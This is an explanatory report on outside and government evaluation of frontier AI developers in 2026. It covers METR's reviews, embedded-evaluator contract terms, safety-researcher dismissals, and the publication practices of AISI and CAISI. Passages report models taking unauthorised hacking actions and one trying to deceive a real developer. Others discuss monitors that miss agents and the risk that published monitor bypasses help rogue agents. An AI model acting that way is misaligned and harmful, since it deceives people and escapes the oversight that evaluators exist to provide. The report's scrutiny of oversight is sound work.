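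Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions in exchange for getting a report at all, but he thought Congress should obtain the full version and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers might then be able to have METR's reasoning checked without showing the evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its research pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In September, Anthropic had said its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. With estimates now close to a doubling, whether the pace has doubled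 could depend on which unreleased models the company counts.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

On the day it published the assessment, METR released a review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which gave the company's own view of the dangers its models posed. METR had published four earlier reviews of this kind since October 2025. They give readers both the developer's argument and an outsider's criticism of it. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw drafts of Anthropic's report with and without the redactions, so it could judge what the public would be missing.

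The third, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), came out in May. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, like any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

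The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked as reassuring as if they had all put it at 1%.

METR also criticised the wording of the survey, which told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher danger level in or out. Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use.

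Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so if Anthropic had vetoed it, outsiders could have noticed that it was missing. They would have had no such sign if a company had withdrawn from METR's four-developer pilot.

### One review in two versions

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of the review. The original covered Anthropic's risk report as it stood that day, while the updated version allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make in response. METR published both on 8 May, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original.

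METR removed one significant criticism and one minor one from the updated version. The significant one concerned Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Five of the 16 employees had at first given an answer other than "unlikely", and one of them never answered the question directly, even after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

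| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report under review | As it stood on 27 April | With the corrections METR expected |
| Anthropic's account of the survey | No participant thought the model met the threshold | One participant never directly answered |
| METR's view of how Anthropic presented the evidence | One significant issue | No issues |
| METR's view of the survey's design | Significant issues | Significant issues |
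| METR's overall judgement | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate | The same |

Without the appendix to METR's updated version, readers would not have known that Anthropic had miscounted, and the original alone would not have shown that METR expected a correction. Comparing the two versions also shows which criticisms Anthropic's expected changes left unresolved, including the lack of any answer between 0% and 50%.

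This format can also expose pressure on an evaluator. If METR had toned down a criticism between the two versions without a good reason, readers could have found the change by comparing them. They can't make this comparison for the Hugging Face report because the investigators didn't publish their earlier drafts.

However, the original was not METR's first draft. Anthropic had seen the list of disagreements a month earlier, and comparing the two versions would not reveal any changes METR made in the meantime. Publishing the text as it stood before the developer's first comments would reveal more, though the evaluator might then have to publish mistakes it could easily have corrected. The updated version also described changes that Anthropic had not yet made. METR promised another review if the final changes differed in ways that affected its opinion.

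METR had already used two versions for its March review of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur.

Both versions of the May review included the criticism that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when AI could make research dramatically faster long before that. In the August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026).

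This doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate of a doubling, which compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, not with what it would be without AI. But METR had also read a private version of the August report and other non-public data. According to Scripps News, it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers can't see the private version, but they can at least learn from METR's review in which direction the public one is likely to mislead them.

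## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: the fight over publication terms

METR had negotiated its terms one project at a time, and in many of those projects the developer could have blocked the report or removed most of its evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised a more permanent arrangement known as embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access to their systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would also control their own findings. Turning these promises into contracts took until mid-November, and a key difficulty was that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

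### The promises and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first stage of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Reuters reported that Amodei wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", evidently meaning control by the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to follow Anthropic and spoke of "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, Charnock and colleagues note.

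Neither phrase about editorial freedom specifies who decides which facts are confidential. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI could have removed nearly all the evidence for those conclusions.

Evaluators tried to fill this gap on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it at first, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 200 had done so by October. They asked for five things:

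1. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
2. Each company should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and publish both findings and evidence.
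4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

The signatories accepted redactions to protect critical intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but only through a process with a time limit. The limit would stop a developer from blocking a report by reviewing it indefinitely, as the approval clause that OpenAI released in 2025 would have allowed. The word "critical" is harder to enforce, because a developer could plausibly apply it to almost any detail of its training methods, and the signatories didn't propose anyone to settle such a dispute.

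The first condition would probably rule out Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which Anthropic had announced as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was also promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. Some signatories had their own interest in the outcome, since they run organisations that hoped to do this work. They signed in a personal capacity, so the letter didn't bind their employers.

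### OpenAI's own principles

OpenAI published its version four days later, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that much of the document rests on the safety case, a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. The argument includes its assumptions and whatever risk remains. Outside assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to its conditions. They would also look for training methods that reward deception, and test the safeguards with partial knowledge of how they work.

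OpenAI agreed with the evaluators that assessors should control their findings and disclose their methods and conflicts. But it also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing, and it wanted developers to have time to fix problems before publication and be able to request redactions. Some agreement on scope is unavoidable because nobody can examine everything at once, but it also makes it easy to keep a subject out of a report without redacting it. The Hugging Face investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so OpenAI had nothing on that subject to remove.

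Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, had a more basic worry about audits and verification. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make standard claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and a model that does well on an alignment test may only have learned to do well on the test.

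When an accountant signs off a company's books, investors don't need to see every invoice, because accountants share rules about what the signature means. AI evaluators have no such rules, so two competent ones could read the same files and disagree, as METR's own staff did about the pace of research at Anthropic. A verdict whose evidence has been redacted is therefore worth much less than it would be in an established profession.

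### What the companies wanted in October

According to two people who spoke to Reuters anonymously, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, about three weeks after their promises. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

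Outside researchers had already worked under supervision that summer, when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system with company escorts and on devices that never left the premises, Reuters reported. The ban on working at two developers could have done more harm than supervision. If it had applied to whole organisations, METR could not have examined both companies, and few others could have replaced it. Both companies later signed with METR, so any such rule can only have applied to individuals or teams.

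Neither company fully denied the account in its reply to Reuters. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe *all* of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

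OpenAI's answer does not rule out a right to approve parts of a text. Reuters had also seen a contract of the kind that developers already use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent. Such a clause can restrict publication nearly as much as a veto, as in the Hugging Face investigation. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position in the talks had changed by 8 October, and the company published its terms a week later.

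### Anthropic's three tiers

METR made its own proposal on 14 October, calling for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, according to Reuters, Anthropic announced a three-tier access system.

In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. Evaluators in the third tier also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights.

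METR was the only evaluator in the third tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In these accounts, Anthropic didn't say who was in the second tier or which tier Faculty was in. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Employees could share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customers' data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic worried that architecture details could leak because the evaluators might also work for other companies, but it said it would generally try to share them when there was a strong enough reason. The six also work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see what they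 are doing.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories that the company defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

In a hypothetical case, METR finds that Anthropic's monitors miss one type of agent, and explains why in a paragraph on how the company trained that agent. Anthropic removes the paragraph on the grounds that it contains training information. METR can still publish the finding and say that Anthropic removed an explanation METR considers harmless. Readers then know that the two disagree but can't tell who is right. Even so, Anthropic has to weigh keeping the paragraph secret against a public complaint from the evaluator it chose.

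Fixing the categories of redactable information in advance makes it harder for a company to invent a reason for secrecy after reading a bad result. Broader categories offer less protection, and Anthropic has described information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. Redactions as heavy as those in METR's separate study of Anthropic's research pace would leave METR's conclusions intact but give readers little evidence to check them against.

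The first tier is harder to defend. A right to redact would be enough to protect the dangerous details that a review of biological risks may well contain. Anthropic's other reason, that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work, supports letting Anthropic comment on drafts and correct mistakes. Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, so whether SecureBio gets them depends on a company that has just read its criticism.

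Anthropic compared its scheme to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but conceded that the parallel was imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

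On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership along with their accounts, which appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

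Balesni said that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

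OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, that it had never fired anyone for doing so, and that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It gave no further details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

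The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking up about safety, but that doesn't settle whether the alleged violation involved contact with METR. Korbak could be right about what OpenAI told him, and OpenAI could still sincerely believe that he had shared something he shouldn't have. Outsiders have no evidence to settle whether he did, or whether OpenAI used the alleged violation as a pretext.

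Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR five weeks later, which suggests it did not pull back entirely, although the agreement covered less than METR had proposed.

Whoever is right, someone at OpenAI who gets a question from an evaluator now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders, but doesn't know what they did wrong. The signatories of the open letter had asked for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but did not mention the employees who talk to them.

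### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord that AI executives had signed in September. The work differs by evaluator.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is testing four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it couldn't assess.

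METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

Transluce, a research non-profit, is spending six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The two plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. As Mowshowitz points out, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter, so Transluce accepted less than he had called a minimum two months earlier.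 It may have judged that a limited pilot was the best way to get a better second pilot.

The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but helping to fix a model is different from evaluating it publicly.

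Many researchers objected that the assessors did not get the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI could also approve each member of the outside team. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a check that was one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting embedded evaluators.

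OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Ahmad described the access as deep, and by the standards of 2025 it is. GPT-5's testers had a few weeks with a model and had to submit their reports for approval, whereas these assessors may see source code, training data and the records of monitoring systems. But the critics are right about the promise, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would have trouble doing an ordinary job.

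### Findings that come from conversations

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo's assessors can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if it has independent proof or a formal attestation, which is a statement from OpenAI confirming the fact. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

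Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend in October. Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this and can publish if it does. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for a gap in the monitor's records and publish if it finds one. If the records are missing too, Apollo can report only that OpenAI refused an attestation and that this leaves Apollo less sure about internal monitoring.

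There are good reasons to check such claims. Engineers can misremember or know only part of a system, so a careful evaluator would want more than one person's word before accusing a company. Staff may also speak more freely if a casual remark can't appear in a report. An evaluator that can disclose a refusal is also better off than METR and Redwood Research were when they reviewed OpenAI's monitoring and couldn't independently disclose redactions.

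But the rule gives OpenAI the most power over facts that don't appear in its records, such as a warning that a manager ignored or a safety check that staff skipped because of a deadline. These are among the main things outsiders hope to learn from interviews. An evaluator with full editorial control would normally decide how much weight to give a witness, and could write that two engineers had described the problem and that OpenAI disputed it.

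The rule also makes it harder to protect a source. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns that someone has talked, and the short list of approved contacts may reveal who. After the dismissals, employees have reason to consider this risk before they answer.

### Time to repair

OpenAI's November protocols also cover "responsible disclosure periods", in line with its September principle that developers should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers have long worked this way, and Irregular is doing the same with the flaws it found while testing GPT-6 Astra.

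If an embedded evaluator publishes a way to get past a monitor, it can help a rogue agent until someone fixes the monitor. But many other findings, such as a conclusion that training rewarded deception, would not help an attacker, and customers and regulators might want them immediately. A fixed delay would treat both kinds of finding the same way. It would also mean that the public usually learned of a problem only when the company announced it had solved it.

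Readers may not be able to check that news either. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had repaired every weakness their monitoring review found in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs when they published their summary. A repair period is more useful to the public if the evaluator can use it to test the repair.

OpenAI also had legal reasons to care about timing. California sued the company in the same week as the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An assessor's published findings could become evidence in such a case. Charnock and colleagues list legal risk among the reasons developers hesitate to give evaluators access. They recommend agreeing beforehand on clear rules for publication, redaction and court-ordered disclosure.

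### The terms compared

The table sets Anthropic's tiers beside Apollo's agreement, OpenAI's earlier monitoring review and what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Arrangement | Who may block findings | What the developer may redact | Can the evaluator mention redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Anything, through its approval right | Only if Anthropic approves the text |
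| Anthropic, second and third tiers (METR in the third) | Nobody | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Yes, and it can dispute them |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | OpenAI, for staff accounts that Apollo can't prove independently | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Yes, and it can explain their effect |
| OpenAI, monitoring review of July and August | Both sides agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
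| Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Nobody | Sensitive information, narrowly defined | Yes, and it should say whether they matter |

OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI's published contract excerpts from 2025 contained no such limit. But an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always involve some confidential information, so OpenAI will usually have a permitted reason to request its removal. OpenAI is restrained mainly by Apollo's right to tell readers how a redaction affected the argument.

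### How close the terms come to the recommendations

Charnock and colleagues want quarterly reports that include the evaluators' evidence, the limits of their work and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet acted on. Apollo's two reports in four months at OpenAI would keep to that pace, but only until the engagement ends. Transluce's engagement is shorter, at six weeks. METR's place at Anthropic looks more lasting, and METR is free to publish, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have committed to a schedule of reports.

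The paper favors continuous assessments because developers' systems change so quickly. Events at OpenAI in 2026 support this view. An evaluator who left in April and returned in September would have missed both the agents' message boards and the attack on Hugging Face.

They also recommend a narrow right to redact. Anthropic's written terms for its upper tiers match this, while Apollo's agreement has a wider exception for anything confidential. Anthropic meets the recommendation on editorial control for METR but not for SecureBio. OpenAI meets most of it for Apollo, but not the attestation rule.

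The gap in access is larger. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should receive whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is. METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close to this. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. These are legitimate reasons, but they are broad enough to cover most requests. Access and publication rights can't fully replace each other, because an evaluator can't report on a document, or object to its being withheld, without knowing it exists.

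Two other recommendations would help when information must stay secret. Evaluators should be able to take serious or unresolved concerns to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so that someone with authority over the company reads what the public can't. The developer should also publish a reply that lists which recommendations it will adopt and when. Readers could then follow up on those commitments even if they never saw the evidence behind them.

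### The next contract

A dispute about the evaluators' own rules followed in December. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had cited the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of good terms. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules overlook recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, an evaluator decides to be lenient after the company under review offers him a job at four times his salary.

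Bak-Coleman also describes the forum's members as closely tied to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between the two. Such ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and he goes too far when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". But his point about job offers is strong, and it applies even more to people who spend months working beside a possible employer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosures of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period protects an evaluator's judgement if it bars them from joining the developer, but one that only bars them from joining a rival protects the developer's secrets instead.

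He is also right that no such standard can remove the influence of future access, because Anthropic and OpenAI could honour every publication right in these contracts and still choose not to renew them. METR and the Hugging Face investigators had already admitted to feeling this influence. The new agreements may strengthen it because they give evaluators more to lose. SecureBio could move up a tier, Transluce hopes for a second and deeper assessment, and METR has yet to agree the scope of its next review of OpenAI's monitoring.

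## Government testers: the British institute publishes, the American one is told to stop

Government testers don't depend on developers' fees or contracts to stay open, so they should find it easier than private evaluators to publish bad news. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, are both publicly funded. They started as close partners, and in late 2024 they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the second half of 2026, AISI was publishing several reports a month, while Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing.

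### What AISI chooses to publish

AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It makes a looser promise to the public, saying on its website that it shares "many of our tools, findings, and organisational updates", which leaves it free to keep the rest. In July 2026, for example, it compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of the best closed ones. The comparison included "internal evaluations" from 2025, so AISI evidently doesn't publish every test when it runs it.

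Some of AISI's publications pool results, such as the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied across companies. The announcement didn't name the companies with the weakest protection. The department said the report would be published regularly and was not meant to recommend policies.

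AISI names the model in many of its other reports, including some that are awkward for the developer. In November 2025 it published lessons from alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Under OpenAI's published contract terms, a private tester would have needed permission to publish that finding.

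AISI has also published its own failures. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran 122 hacking tests on seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and in one case it tried to deceive a real software developer. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' safeguards. It disclosed the incident in August, even though investigators found no harm outside the test. In October, it described its security changes and published an analysis of why the model had behaved this way.

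### A report with its limits attached

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks). AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and did not plant a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

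Two OpenAI models did. The table combines figures from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

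AISI disclosed many conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. The introduction to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders. It was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users, and it lacked recent security updates. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended, though no passwords.

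The mistake matters more than the small number of runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20, so the runs show that it succeeds most of the time under these conditions. But every run began with the same mistake, so more runs would not show how the models would have done without it. AISI plans to test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

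A larger budget, better software around the models or a human guide might also have improved the results. AISI therefore called its findings a minimum. It thought the models' real abilities probably exceeded what it had shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Because AISI wrote its own report, readers got the success rate and the set-up error together. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, about two weeks before the public saw AISI's results, so the report was less useful as a warning. OpenAI had at least disclosed the general danger by placing both Astra models at the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety policy.

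### What CAISI used to publish

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, its new instructions included leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and coordinating with defence and intelligence agencies. Officials renamed it again in 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

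Besides the joint reports of 2024, CAISI had published assessments of what models could do and how they compared, including some of Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points or censored answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". CAISI's findings on GPT-5, however, seem to have reached the public only through OpenAI.

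The first sign of a change came in May 2026. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for testing before release. By 11 May the announcement had been deleted from its website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, and officials offered no explanation. The deletion did not necessarily end the agreements, but it removed an official record of the planned tests.

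### The instruction of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. It set out a plan to vet advanced models for national-security risks 30 days before release, according to CNAS's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). About a week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The article, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

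The administration doesn't appear to have published the instruction or a justification for it. The Journal linked it to growing worry about models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for testing to give more weight to security. But some officials saw a contest for control. In their view, Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Asked for comment, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

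The instruction covered only publication, and CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies. In July, CAISI and AISI still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that the model was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

There are innocent explanations for this exception. Kimi K3 held no American company's secrets, and AISI could probably have published the results alone if CAISI had withdrawn. Officials may also have objected less to a report in which a Chinese model came off worse. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He asked the Commerce Secretary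 for the specific reasons for the halt by 1 September.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had written to Cairncross about the reported halt on 26 June. He argued in a statement (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical.

The halt was still in place in early November. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials told AP about the request. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

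The halt was supposed to last until the government had implemented the order, but outsiders can't easily tell how far that work has got. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents about the new testing framework, even though the government had reached an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

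### The model AISI did not get

AISI can publish its findings, but it can't force a developer to give it a model to test. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI wasn't involved in testing an Anthropic model before release. Comparable American organisations did get access.

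Anthropic declined to comment on its reasons. The week before, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to exclude AISI, but nobody has confirmed this.

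A partial explanation is that Anthropic at first let only vetted American organisations use Mythos 5.1, because it can do sensitive work in biology and cybersecurity. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite similar limits.

AISI's July incident may also have played a part. Anthropic had responded to it by pausing some outside cyber evaluations and tightening its controls, which would be a reasonable precaution after a model had targeted real people. Publishing the incident may also have lost AISI some of Anthropic's goodwill. There is no evidence for this, and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the incident. But because the company gave no reason, other testers can't rule it out, and they may be more careful about what they publish.

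AISI could still test Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but Fable blocks some of the work that Mythos allows. Testing a public model would also come too late to influence its release. In 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers access to several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, and said their findings had led to changes in its defences.

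British officials feared a wider trend of companies withholding models. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get new models from either company, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI did not shut AISI out for long, since AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. The Zero Energy report covered no Anthropic model, though AISI said it expected to test other developers' models in future.

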